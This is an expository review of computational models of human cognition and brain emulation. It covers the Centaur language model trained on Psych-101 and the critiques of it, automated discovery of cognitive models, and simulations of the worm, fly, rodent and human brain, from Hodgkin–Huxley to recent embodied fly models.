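The contests over gambles and word reading each concerned one kind of task. In July 2025 forty researchers published Centaur, a single model of 160 experiments and the language model at the centre of the dispute over prediction and explanation. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) reports that training it on human choices took about five days on one graphics processor. If five days of training are enough to produce an accurate model of cognition, then researchers spent the preceding decades mostly gathering data and waiting for computers.

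### From experiments to transcripts

The group looked for public data sets that listed every choice a person made and that would lose little when turned into text. They transcribed the experiments by hand, with each transcript covering one person's whole session, starting with the instructions. In one gardening task, a line records that a tree with level 4 leafiness and level 1 branchiness came up in the North garden, that the participant pressed J to reject it, and that planting it would have earned 50 points. The full collection, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people, or about 178 each. Most of it concerns learning and decision-making, and most of the participants come from rich Western countries.

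The starting point was Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion weights that anyone can download. Retraining all of the weights would have been expensive, so the group froze them and added small adapters to the layers:

output = input × W + α × (input × L₁ × L₂)

W is the layer's frozen table of weights, and α scales the adapter's contribution. Only L₁ and L₂ change during training. In a layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, W holds about 67 million numbers. L₁ has 8,192 rows and 8 columns, and L₂ has 8 rows and 8,192 columns, so together they hold 131,072 numbers, about 0.2% as many. Across the whole model, the adapters amounted to 0.15% of Llama's weights, or roughly 100 million numbers.

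During training, Centaur went through the transcripts once, predicting each piece of text from what came before. Training adjusted the adapters only where the next piece was a human response, so Centaur learned to predict people's choices, not the instructions. When the group trained it for longer, it started to fit noise in the data. They held out a tenth of the participants in each experiment for testing.

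### A typical probability of 64%

On the held-out participants Centaur's average penalty (the negative log-likelihood) was 0.44, against 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for a set of specialist models from the psychology literature. Raising e to the power of minus the penalty turns these numbers back into probabilities. Centaur typically gave a 64% chance to what the person did, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialist models. (This is a geometric mean, which punishes confident mistakes. A model that gives 90% to one choice and 40% to the next scores 60%, not 65%.)

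Binz and colleagues report that Centaur beat the specialist models in all but one experiment. Psychologists had once proposed judging general models by a "cognitive decathlon" of ten experiments, and Binz and colleagues compare Centaur's result to winning sixteen of these.

The specialist models were weaker than this suggests. *Centaur* (2024), the preprint of the same work, lists them with their scores. For digit span and several other memory and attention tasks, the "specialist" was just a table of how often people gave each answer for each correct answer. None of them was an ACT-R model. For the two large collections of gambles, CPC18 and Choices13k, the specialist model was a version of prospect theory, although BEAST-GB had already done far better than prospect theory on CPC18. The prospect theory model got a penalty of about 0.66 on both, compared with 0.69 for tossing a coin. On the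 gardening task, where people only accept or reject a tree, the specialist model got 0.91, worse than tossing a coin.

Llama's results show the same weakness. Without any training on Psych-101, Llama beat the specialist model in 24 of the 32 rows of the preprint's table that include a specialist model. Centaur itself lost to the specialist model in two of those rows, the horizon task (a slot machine game) and a grammar task in which the specialist model was a lookup table of people's answers at each point in the session.

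The specialist models also used one set of parameters for everyone, whereas psychologists normally fit a model to each person separately. Centaur could adapt to each person because its input included that person's earlier choices.

### Above the noise ceiling

Binz and colleagues' estimate of a noise ceiling shows how much those earlier choices contribute. They could make the estimate for only two experiments, Choices13k and a study of choices between money now and money later, because in most of the others each response depends on what happened before. Centaur scored well above the ceiling on both.

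A model can score above the estimated ceiling because the usual calculation treats all differences between answers to the same question as noise. A model given a person's earlier answers can predict some of those differences. Similarly, sorting the Swiss students into groups lowered the best achievable error. In CPC18, a related case, each person faced the same pair of gambles 25 times, so the last choice is a strong clue to the next.

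The group then had Centaur predict each response without the person's earlier ones. It did about as well as the specialist models and reached roughly half of the estimated ceiling. Centaur's lead over psychology's existing models on these two experiments therefore came from the person's earlier responses. Using them is still useful for prediction, and habits are a real part of behaviour, but it isn't what most people would take "understanding how we choose between gambles" to mean.

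Binz and colleagues also used the uncertainty in Centaur's predictions to predict nearly four million response times, because people tend to be slower when they are less sure. A statistical model using Centaur's uncertainty explained 87% of the variance in response times, compared with 77% using the specialist models' uncertainty and 75% using Llama's. These figures aren't comparable with the ones for reading aloud, because they include differences in people's overall speed, which the statistical model estimates separately.

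### A new story, a third option, a new domain

Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments outside its training data, which is harder than predicting new participants' choices on familiar tasks. One experiment was a new version of the two-step task, with magic carpets instead of spaceships. In the original, a person chooses one of two spaceships, which usually flies to one planet but occasionally to the other, and then looks for treasure there. Someone who finds treasure after an unusual flight can either pick the same spaceship again or work out that the other one is more likely to go to that planet.

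| Test | What was new | Centaur | Llama | Specialist model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step task with magic carpets | The cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Maggie's farm, a slot machine game | A third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Questions based on a law school admission test | The domain (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

The numbers are average penalties. Centaur's advantage on Maggie's farm looks very large partly because the specialist model kept the settings it had learned on a two-option game. That model did little better than guessing among three options, which would score 1.10. Psych-101 included games with more than three options, so a third option was not very new to Centaur. Logical reasoning was further from the training data, and the extra training raised the typical probability the language model gave to people's answers from 15% to 19%.

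The group tested six more tasks, including moral dilemmas and economic games. Centaur clearly improved on Llama in five of them. In the sixth, which required a long series of decisions, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Oh and Gobet later got less encouraging results when they tested models of the same type on new experiments.

### Letting the model play by itself

All of these tests gave Centaur the person's real earlier choices. A harder test is to make it play the whole game without them.

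Binz and colleagues compared Centaur's simulated behavior with people's on three tasks. On the horizon task, Centaur earned 54.1 points on average and people earned 52.8, and the two showed similar amounts of deliberate exploration. On the two-step task, Centaur's simulated players varied as people do. Some repeated choices that had been rewarded, while others worked out which choice was likely to lead to a reward. The third task was a game of predicting other players. Centaur predicted human players correctly 64% of the time but an artificial player only 35% of the time. Human participants had also found the artificial player harder to predict.

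*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) reports similar simulations with much worse results, in one case on the same task. In the horizon task, the experimenter dictates the first four choices, and the player then makes either one free choice or six. Exploring the less familiar machine is more useful with six choices left, and people do explore more then. Namazova and colleagues found neither this effect in Centaur's own play nor the improvement that people show over the six choices.

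Binz and colleagues measured total reward and a single estimate of exploration for each simulated player, while Namazova and colleagues plotted how often the player chose the better machine at each turn. A simulated player can earn a human-like score without playing as a human would, which could explain part of the disagreement, though not why only one group found human-like exploration.

In another of their tests, one of two slot machines paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swapped after fifty plays. Centaur predicted another player's choices better than Llama did, but when it played by itself it adapted less well than Llama, and in some runs it never left the machine that now paid out less often. The test compared Centaur with a learning equation, not with people, so it is stronger evidence that Centaur failed to adapt than that it behaved differently from humans.

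The third test used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which is not in Psych-101. People sort cards by colour, shape or number without knowing which rule applies, and the rule changes without warning. Centaur stuck to the old rule far more often than people did, and also abandoned the right rule more often. A specialist model predicted people's choices better than Centaur did, and behaved more like people when doing the task itself.

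### Taking the instructions away

If Centaur relies so heavily on the record of earlier choices, it might not need information about the task. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on four experiments where Centaur had done especially well, including the gardening task. Its lead over the specialist models in the preprint's table is also largest on these four. They altered the input in three ways.

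| What Centaur received | Experiments where it still beat the specialist model |
|---|---|
| The record of the session, without the instructions | 4 of 4 |
| The record, with a false instruction always to output J | 4 of 4 |
| Only the string of choices, with no description of anything | 2 of 4 |

In the first two conditions, Centaur also beat Llama on two of the four tasks, even though Llama had the full input. Centaur predicted best with the original instructions in every case, so it made some use of them. But Liu and Ding conclude that it doesn't truly understand the instructions and that it draws on statistical patterns in the data, such as whether people tend to repeat a response or alternate.

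The false instruction is the most striking of the three conditions but probably the least informative. The transcript still showed a person pressing other keys, so anyone asked to guess that person's next move would rely on the record rather than the instruction. Centaur was trained to make that kind of prediction. However, the result does count against using Centaur as a stand-in for a participant, who would be expected to follow the instruction.

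The bare string of choices is stronger evidence, though some of it reflects a limitation of the specialist models. In at least three of the four experiments, those models could not use a person's habit of repeating or alternating keys. Adding that ability would have been easy and would have made the comparison fairer.

Xie and Zhu reached a similar conclusion in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*. They tested Centaur with the task description and the history of choices separately. Centaur could beat specialist models without the description, but it did worse than them on some tasks when it had the description and no history. The latter result matches what Binz and colleagues found when they removed the history.

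### Behaviour that no person shows

Another way to test a model of people is to ask it to do something people can't. Bowers and colleagues report in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that simple changes to an experiment, or absurd instructions, make Centaur behave in wildly implausible ways. O'Grady (2025), a *Science* news story titled *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical*, gives examples from critics in which Centaur recalled far more digits than any person could and produced reaction times faster than a human body allows.

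People who hear a long list of digits have to hold it in memory, and most lose track after about seven. A language model has the whole list in its input and can copy from it. Centaur was trained on transcripts in which people made mistakes on lists of ordinary length, so it can reproduce those mistakes, but nothing in its design makes a longer list harder to remember. ACT-R fails on long lists as people do, without being fitted to any data on them.

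Bowers and colleagues add that even if Centaur passed such tests, it would not give psychologists an explanation. Similarly, Olivia Guest, whose work with Martin on theory-building came up earlier, told The New York Times (2025) that "prediction in this context is a red herring." Russ Poldrack, a cognitive scientist at Stanford University, was more positive, telling the same newspaper that Centaur was "pretty impressive". Even Bowers and colleagues call Psych-101 a valuable resource.

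### The Newell Test, graded twice

The preprint claimed that Centaur was the first model to satisfy most of the criteria in the Newell Test. Centaur's makers judged that it met nine of the twelve, left self-awareness undecided, and gave it no credit for development or evolution.

Orr and colleagues assessed the finished model against the same list and judged that it met three items: its store of knowledge, its use of language and, with reservations, its ability to cope with the unexpected. Much of the disagreement comes from different views of what counts as the model. Llama's design can learn almost anything during training, but the weights are fixed once training ends. Centaur can adjust its predictions as a transcript grows. Its makers count this as learning, but the critics don't because the adjustments are lost when the session ends.

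They also disagree about speed, and on this point the critics are right. The preprint reports that Centaur needs about 30 minutes to simulate a two-step session that takes a person 20, and calls this almost real time. But the 30 minutes depends on the hardware. Newell wanted a theory to imply how long each mental step takes. ACT-R does this, at a twentieth of a second per rule, but Centaur does not.

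Orr and colleagues also raise a problem with the transcripts. In a go/no-go experiment, participants see signals flash up and must press a key for some and hold back for others, whereas Centaur gets a written account. Nobody has given people the written version, so it is unclear whether the people and the model did the same task. In the preprint, Centaur's penalty on go/no-go was 0.0000, which would mean it predicted every response with near-certainty. Since people make mistakes on the real task, the transcripts probably leave out whatever made it hard.

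The critics' complaint about Centaur's size is less convincing. They point out that the model has about 7,000 weights for every choice in the data, but only its adapters, with about ten weights per choice, were trained on those choices. That is still a lot, but testing the model on people whose choices were left out of training guards against the worst overfitting.

### One task or 160?

In August 2026 the same group (Orr, Cranford and colleagues) went further in *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models*, denying that Centaur is a general model at all. They imagine a demon that can write a complete description of any task, including the procedure used to carry it out, and can tell whether two descriptions are the same. If it compared Centaur's 160 experiments two at a time, it would find all 12,720 pairs identical, because in every experiment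 Centaur reads a text about someone taking part and predicts what comes next.

The description is accurate, but the conclusion depends heavily on how "task" is defined. If a task includes the procedure that carries it out, any system with one procedure can have only one task. That would include ACT-R, which runs the same cycle of matching and firing rules in every experiment. Its defenders would answer that the rules differ from task to task, but so do the patterns of activity inside a language model. The distinction between predicting a participant and being one still holds, and it helps explain why Centaur is better at forecasting other people's choices than at playing by itself.

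Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, object to how people interpret the results. They warn against the "ascription fallacy", which is to assume that a machine that matches human performance achieves it the way humans do. The two clocks illustrated this mistake. The researchers gave other language models background text about the two-step task. Without special training on the task, these models predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, and in some comparisons the difference was not statistically significant.

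They make the same argument about the brain scans. Binz and colleagues had used Centaur's internal activity to predict brain scans of 94 people doing the two-step task, and it predicted them better than Llama's did. The predictions were best for the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, and the participants were pressing keys with their right hands. A model that predicts key presses well should do well there. On scans of five people reading sentences, the gain over Llama was barely detectable. Da Pelo and colleagues found that models without Centaur's training could also match brain activity closely.

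Orr and colleagues note that the Centaur preprint presented a unified model of cognition and that the published article was more cautious. The article describes a general predictive model as a first step, with the theory to come later. CORE, a 2026 model by two of the same researchers, partly addresses the critics' objections because its memory is built on psychological principles and it is tested without human input.

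### More data, and other models

Centaur soon had successors. Oh and Gobet describe several that use other kinds of data. Be.FM draws on the behavioural science literature, Socrates on large social surveys, and HumanLLM on social media. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) combines measuring people's traits, predicting individuals and simulating whole populations. One of its data sets pairs people's tweets with their answers to a questionnaire about perseverance. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) applies the approach outside the psychology laboratory, to how programmers understand code.

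These models let researchers try to predict a wider range of behaviour. They mostly use different data and tests, so comparing their scores doesn't show how fast accuracy is rising.

*Psych-201*, the page inviting contributions to the successor to Psych-101, set a target of 100 million choices from nearly a million people. The finished collection has 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people, according to *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026). That is about a quarter of the target, and about 2.4 times as many responses as Psych-101 has. The new collection also includes more studies of children and of people outside the West than Psych-101, and records details such as age and nationality.

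The same paper found that post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant, makes it behave less like people. Similarly, the vision networks that were best at recognising objects stopped being the best match for monkey neurons. Companies train their models to give correct and useful answers, which people in experiments often don't give. So psychologists can't count on improvements in chatbots to produce more accurate models of the mind.

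### Programs that write the models

Centaur predicts human choices without explaining them, but researchers can use it to look for an explanation. Binz and colleagues tried this on an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing which of four experts had rated each one positively. The experts differed in how often they were right.

They first gave the transcripts to DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason step by step, and asked it what strategies people were using. Among other answers, it suggested that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. The researchers wrote this as an equation. It fitted people's choices better than the three strategies in the original study, scoring 181.7 on a measure that penalises extra adjustable numbers (lower is better). Centaur scored 72.5, so the equation was still missing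 some of the pattern in people's choices.

They then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the equation didn't. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a better expert liked it. This suggested that people weigh both considerations at once:

value = s × (ratings weighted by expert) + (1 − s) × (number of positive ratings)

The experts' weights, from best to worst, are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Suppose only the best expert likes product A, and the two worst like product B. A's value is s × 1 + (1 − s) × 1, which is 1 whatever s is. B's value is s × 0.375 + (1 − s) × 2. When s is 0.5, B's value is 1.19, so B looks better. When s is 0.7, it is 0.86, so A looks better. Under the earlier rule, B would always have looked better.

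The new equation scored 71.7, slightly better than Centaur, and is easy to read. But the researchers found the improvement by inspecting particular choices and then scored the equation on the same people, so it still needs to be tested on new people. The researchers also did much of the work, choosing which of DeepSeek-R1's answers to pursue and coming up with the weighted version themselves.

Other work has automated more of the process. GeCCo, a system by Milena Rmus and colleagues (2025), gives a language model the instructions for a task, some of the data and a template for a program. Rmus and four of these colleagues also worked on Centaur. The language model proposes cognitive models as short programs, ordinary fitting methods set their adjustable numbers, and the language model receives the scores and tries again. Oh and Gobet report that the resulting programs matched or beat both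 Centaur and the best models written by hand.

In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Pablo Samuel Castro and colleagues (2025) used a language model to evolve programs that predict choices. The language model repeatedly rewrites a population of programs, and the ones that predict best are kept and rewritten again. On data from humans, rats and fruit flies learning which choices bring rewards, the resulting programs predicted choices better than the leading hand-built model for each species.

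Li Ji-An, Marcus Benna and Marcelo Mattar (2025) trained neural networks with one to four units instead of using language models. These networks are small enough for a researcher to plot everything they do. On six well-studied learning tasks, they often predicted the behavior of individual people and animals better than the classical equations, and about as well as much larger networks.

Automated search has therefore worked best on tasks like the two-slot-machine task at the start of this history. These tasks can be described briefly, and they have plenty of data and decades of published models. A language model will have been trained on many of those publications, so some of the cognitive models it produces may recombine ideas that psychologists had already proposed. That would still save time, but there is less reason to expect the same success in modeling, say, how people understand a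 story, where there are few good models to recombine and no agreed score to improve.

### The case against automating cognitive science

Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest, both at Radboud University, argue that cognitive science can't be automated. They and their colleagues have published a proof that learning a human-like system from data is computationally intractable. They also object to treating accurate prediction as the purpose of the field. In earlier work, van Rooij and Giosuè Baggio argued that psychologists should first ask what could make capacities such as learning a language possible, and collect and fit experimental effects later, if at all.

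The automated searches used so far begin after someone has chosen the task, the data and the score, and usually the form the answer may take. Such a search can find a better learning rule for slot-machine tasks, but it can't reveal that these tasks are a poor way to study learning. Newell's complaint in the 1970s was partly about this problem. Even an excellent program for each of fifty-nine phenomena would leave fifty-nine separate programs.

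I think the argument is strong against the expectation that the whole science can be automated, but much weaker against the uses described here. In the product-rating study, people used a black-box model to find a gap in a readable model, then decided how to interpret it. This is a faster version of something psychologists already do. The proof has to be judged separately, because a problem that is intractable in general can have many easy cases.

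### Which target has come closer?

The most progress has been towards a general model of behaviour. Before 2024, nobody had a single model that produced predictions for 160 different experiments. Researchers can now get a prediction from Centaur for a new experiment without building a model, as long as the experiment can be written as text. It is harder to say how accurate that prediction will be, because Binz and colleagues measured a noise ceiling for only two experiments. When Centaur was not given a person's earlier choices, it got halfway to that ceiling.

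Models of single tasks have improved too, and they are now much quicker to build where data are plentiful. The gains in accuracy are smaller, because psychologists could already predict behavior fairly well on the tasks that suit automated search.

There is little sign that the mechanistic model is closer. Centaur's memory doesn't fade, its processing has no time course, and it did badly in tests on changed conditions. The readable programs are better candidates because each describes steps people might take, but choosing between programs that fit equally well still takes new experiments. Language models may help design those experiments, but researchers still have to recruit volunteers and, for anything text can't capture, bring them into a laboratory.

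## How far have simulations built from a brain's wiring come?

Centaur and its rivals are based on behaviour. Other researchers try to build a mechanistic model by simulating a brain's activity from its nerve cells up. Their first clear success was a model of a single nerve fibre.

### The nerve impulse, 1952

A resting nerve fibre has a voltage across its membrane, and an impulse is a brief reversal of that voltage that travels along the fibre. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, two Cambridge physiologists, studied it in the giant nerve fibre of the squid, which is wide enough to take an electrode down the middle. They held the voltage at a series of fixed levels, measured the current that crossed the membrane at each one, and worked out how much of it was sodium and how much was potassium. Their equation adds the currents up:

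total current = C × (rate of change of V) + g_K × n⁴ × (V − V_K) + g_Na × m³ × h × (V − V_Na) + leak

V is the voltage and C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. Each g is the most current the membrane can pass for that ion per unit of voltage, and V_K and V_Na are the voltages at which potassium and sodium, respectively, stop flowing. The quantities n, m and h lie between 0 and 1, and each changes with the voltage at its own speed. We can picture a potassium channel as having four gates, each open with probability n, and passing current only when all four are open. If n rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the share of open channels increases from 0.8% to 24%.

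A small rise in voltage raises m, so sodium flows in, which raises the voltage further and opens more sodium channels. A moment later h falls and the sodium channels shut, while potassium flows out and brings the voltage back down.

Hodgkin and Huxley had fitted these quantities to currents measured at fixed voltages. When they let the voltage vary freely, the equations produced an impulse of about the right shape, with a threshold and a short period afterwards when no new impulse could start. The equations also predicted that the impulse would travel at 18.8 metres a second, 11% slower than the measured 21.2. Huxley did the sums on a hand-cranked calculator because the university's computer was out of action, and calculating a travelling impulse took him weeks.

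Hodgkin and Huxley had first recorded an impulse from inside a nerve fibre in 1939, so the work took thirteen years, including several when the war interrupted it. They warned that their equations' fit to the data did not prove that their account of the gates was right. The structure of a potassium channel, determined in 1998, has four identical parts around a central pore, which is consistent with the fourth power in their equation.

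Hodgkin and Huxley could measure every current in their equation in the fibre they were modelling, but nobody has been able to do the same for a whole brain, even a very small one.

### A worm with 302 neurons

In 1986 John White, Sydney Brenner and two colleagues published the wiring diagram, or connectome, of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. They had spent more than a decade tracing its 302 neurons through electron microscope pictures. The diagram shows which neurons connect and through how many synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another.

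Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* traces the best-known attempt at such a simulation to a tweet of 1 January 2010, in which the engineer Giovanni Idili announced a New Year's resolution to simulate the whole worm brain. By early 2011 he and Stephen Larson, a neuroscience student, had a team working on what became OpenWorm, an open project to build a virtual worm. The project's February 2026 roadmap (OpenWorm, 2026) still describes a path from a simulation of the 302 neurons to one of the complete animal, with 959 cells. By then the project had published only the first of about two dozen design documents.

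Other groups have reproduced parts of the worm's behaviour. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, find that simulations combining the neurons, the body and its surroundings now reproduce basic behaviours. In one by Mengdi Zhao and colleagues (2024), the worm zigzags towards food. *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) models about fifteen neurons that control crawling, driven by more than a hundred others. The model's settings are constrained by recordings of living worms, and it reproduces their seemingly random switches between crawling forwards and reversing. Forty years after the wiring diagram was published, nobody has simulated a worm that does everything a real one does, including learning from experience.

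The wiring diagram leaves out much of what a modeller needs. *Whole Brain Emulation*, a forum post on a decade without progress on the worm, compares a connectome to a circuit diagram with every component erased and only the wires left. The number of synapses between two neurons is a rough guide to how strongly one affects the other, but the images used to map the wiring don't directly show whether one excites or inhibits the other. They also don't show how each cell responds to its input. Most of the worm's neurons don't fire the all-or-nothing impulses that Hodgkin and Huxley described.

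For *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues used light to switch on neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded which others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. According to The Transmitter, the atlas averages data from 113 genetically identical worms. Directly connected neurons were the most likely to respond to each other, so the wiring carries information, but models based on the anatomy did not reproduce the measured flow of signals.

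Part of the reason is that neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they don't touch. Randi and colleagues showed with mutant worms that this signalling explains some of the mismatch. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* gives a draft map of one large class of these signals. The mapped network is dense, and researchers had hardly studied several of its most connected neurons.

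### The fly brain and its 164 predictions

In October 2024 a large collaboration published the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain. The same month, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) published a running model of 127,400 neurons based on it, in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. The model is far simpler than Hodgkin and Huxley's. Each neuron has a voltage that leaks back towards its resting level. A signal from another neuron pushes the voltage up or down in proportion to the number of synapses between them. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets.

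As a simplified example, suppose each synapse adds 0.25 millivolts and a neuron fires at 7 millivolts above rest. A neuron with 40 synapses onto a second one can make it fire with a single signal. A neuron with 10 synapses has to send at least three signals in quick succession, before the voltage leaks away. The effect of one synapse was the only number Shiu and colleagues did not fix in advance. Software predicted from the microscope images whether each neuron excites or inhibits others.

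They then simulated sugar on the fly's mouthparts. A motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, fired in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths, the neuron fired in 1 of 100 runs.

For a larger test they used light to switch on 106 types of neuron in living flies.

| | Proboscis moved | Proboscis didn't move |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted movement | 10 | 1 |
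| Model predicted no movement | 4 | 91 |

The model was right for 95% of the types, but always predicting "no movement" would have been right for 87%, because most types don't move the proboscis. More impressively, the model picked out ten of the fourteen types that do, with only one false alarm. Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, some against earlier experiments, 91% agreed with the evidence. The figure was 84% without this screen.

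One prediction went against earlier work, which had suggested that a class of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to low salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding except when the sugar was strong, and experiments on real flies confirmed both points. This is the kind of new fact that Lakatos wanted a research programme to predict.

The model also made some wrong predictions. Every neuron in it is silent until something drives it, whereas many real neurons are active all the time. Suppose neuron A inhibits B, and B inhibits C. In a living fly, switching on A can quieten B and so let C fire. In the model, B was never firing, so switching on A has no effect on C. Shiu and colleagues think this is why the model got one neuron type, Phantom, wrong. It also got Usnea wrong, a type that probably works by releasing the sort of drifting chemicals that caused trouble in the worm.

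These are predictions of neural activity and of simple reflexes. The model has no hunger and no memory, and it does not learn.

### Has anyone uploaded a fly?

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems posted a video of a simulated fly that walks to food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim to have connected a complete brain emulation to a virtual body. Millions of people saw the posts, and many took them to mean that someone had uploaded a fly.

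Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The brain is Shiu's model (Shiu was on the team), and the body is a published simulation called NeuroMechFly. A handful of neurons in the brain model determine when the fly walks, turns or grooms, while separate programs that could already imitate a fly's movements control the legs. The team chose some of the links between brain and body "somewhat arbitrarily" by hand, and it calls the simulated vision "decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does.

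In *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the Carboncopies Foundation objects that a body with built-in walking can make almost any signal look like behaviour. The foundation promotes brain emulation, so it has no obvious motive to understate the field's progress. It argues that an emulation should be judged by whether its neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, including when the fly is doing nothing in particular.

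In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) tested this objection by using the worm's wiring diagram to control a fly's body. They connected 148 sensors on the body to the worm's sensory neurons at random, and trained a separate network to turn the output of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements like those of real flies. The combined model walked very realistically. But worms have no legs, and the fly's legs alone have more motor neurons than the worm has neurons, so we learn nothing about either animal from the walking. All the learning took place in the added network, and Brunton and colleagues say that random wiring would have worked just as well. Reviewers for *eLife* called the evidence for the basic claim solid but asked for more analysis.

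In October 2026, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues published a stronger test, *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They used a newer wiring diagram that includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. They did no training and kept Shiu's settings. Two fixed rules, one for the senses and one for the legs, connected the 172,433 neurons to the body. The simulated fly had to find 32 odour sources hidden behind walls in nine arenas.

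| Virtual fly | Brain | What turned its signals into steps | Test against other wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eon Systems | Fly brain without nerve cord | Hand-set links to programs that already imitate flies | None reported |
| Brunton and colleagues | Worm | A network trained to imitate flies | The worm's wiring is itself the wrong wiring, and it walked well |
| Minnick and colleagues | Fly brain and nerve cord | A fixed rule, with no training | Reached 95% of odour sources, against 18% with partners shuffled |

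The shuffled version kept each neuron's number of connections and changed only which neurons it connected to, so the drop from 95% to 18% is good evidence that the real wiring matters. When the researchers replayed the successful fly's leg commands with its senses switched off, the fly reached 2%.

They also tested 15 pathways whose role in real flies is known, using criteria for success that they wrote down beforehand, and seven passed. A pathway generally worked if it supplied at least about 2% of its target's input. The escape pathway failed at its last step because flies use a direct electrical connection there, which the wiring diagram doesn't include. Adding that connection by hand fixed the failure.

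Other errors were harder to excuse. An odour activated 68% of the cells that store memories of smells, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly, until the team cut the strength of one class of connection to 15% of its original value. A neuron that calms those cells in real flies excited them in the model because the software had misidentified its neurotransmitter. The walking rule turns the body away from the side with the stronger leg signals, while a real fly turns towards it. The study is a preprint, so other groups have not yet had time to check it.

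### The ten-year human brain

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at EPFL, made the field's most famous promise at a TED conference in Oxford in July 2009. He said that it was possible to build a human brain and that his team could do it in ten years. He had started the Blue Brain Project with IBM in 2005 to simulate brain tissue in fine detail.

In 2013 the European Union chose Markram's much larger Human Brain Project as one of its flagship research programmes, with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years. In July 2014 neuroscientists sent the European Commission an open letter that eventually gathered more than 800 signatures. They complained that the project was too narrow and badly run, and that its leaders had dropped cognitive neuroscience, the study of how brains produce thought, from its core. Many said they would boycott it. A mediation committee largely agreed with them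 in 2015, and the project took executive control away from Markram and his two fellow directors.

| | Promised | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Brain Project, 2005–2024 | A simulated human brain by about 2019 | In 2015, about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses from a rat's cortex; later, larger pieces of rodent brain |
| Human Brain Project, 2013–2023 | A simulation of the human brain, for about €1 billion | Brain atlases, shared computing tools and models of individual epilepsy patients, for about €600 million; no simulated human brain |

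A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, nearly three million times as many as the 2015 model. The model's builders had no wiring diagram of the tissue, so they inferred the connections from rules about which types of cell tend to meet. The model reproduced some findings that they had not fitted it to, but the simulated tissue had no body and no task, so there was no behaviour to compare it with.

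Both projects have some value, since other researchers use their atlases and software. But the forecast was wrong by a wide margin, and a lack of computing power doesn't fully explain why. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers have since run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, with very simplified neurons. These runs test the hardware. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) lists incomplete biological data among the main remaining barriers, along with memory, speed and energy.

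### Mice watching films and monkeys sorting dots

Simulations of mammal brains have continued to advance in scale and accuracy separately. In November 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese partners announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, run on the supercomputer Fugaku. This demonstrated that a supercomputer can run a model that large, but the team has not yet shown that the simulated activity matches a living mouse's.

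The best predictions of mouse brain activity come from a model built from recordings of neurons rather than from wiring. In 2025 Eric Wang, Andreas Tolias and colleagues published a neural network trained on activity in the visual cortex of mice watching films. It predicted how neurons would respond to new films, and needed only a little extra data to do so for a new mouse. It also predicted responses to kinds of image outside its training, such as drifting dots and noise patterns. This is a strong result by the standards set out earlier, because both the stimuli and the animals were new. But the model predicts activity in the visual cortex, not the mouse's behavior, and like other deep networks that predict visual responses, it may compute them differently from the brain.

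The same group used the model on a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex for which researchers have both recordings of neural activity and a wiring diagram. The model could predict features of the neurons' anatomy, including their type, from the activity alone, which is some evidence that its parts correspond to something real.

A model from Dartmouth, MIT and Stony Brook University is meant to reproduce both brain activity and behaviour. MIT News' *Biology-based brain model matches animals in learning, enables new discovery* describes how Anand Pathak built it from small circuits of a few neurons each, arranged into a cortex, a brainstem, a striatum (which helps to select actions) and a group of cells that inject noise. Early in learning, the noise makes the model try different responses. As it learns which ones work, the cortex and striatum suppress the noise and its choices become more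 consistent.

The team had the model sort patterns of dots into two categories, a task that macaque monkeys had done years earlier. Earl Miller, whose laboratory had recorded the monkeys' brain activity, told Hodžić in *Computational model discovers new types of neurons hidden in decade-old dataset* that the model was "zero-trained", meaning it had never seen any brain data. The researchers compared it with the monkeys only afterwards. It had learned at about the same pace, with similar setbacks. As it improved, the rhythms of its cortex and striatum became more synchronised, as the monkeys' had.

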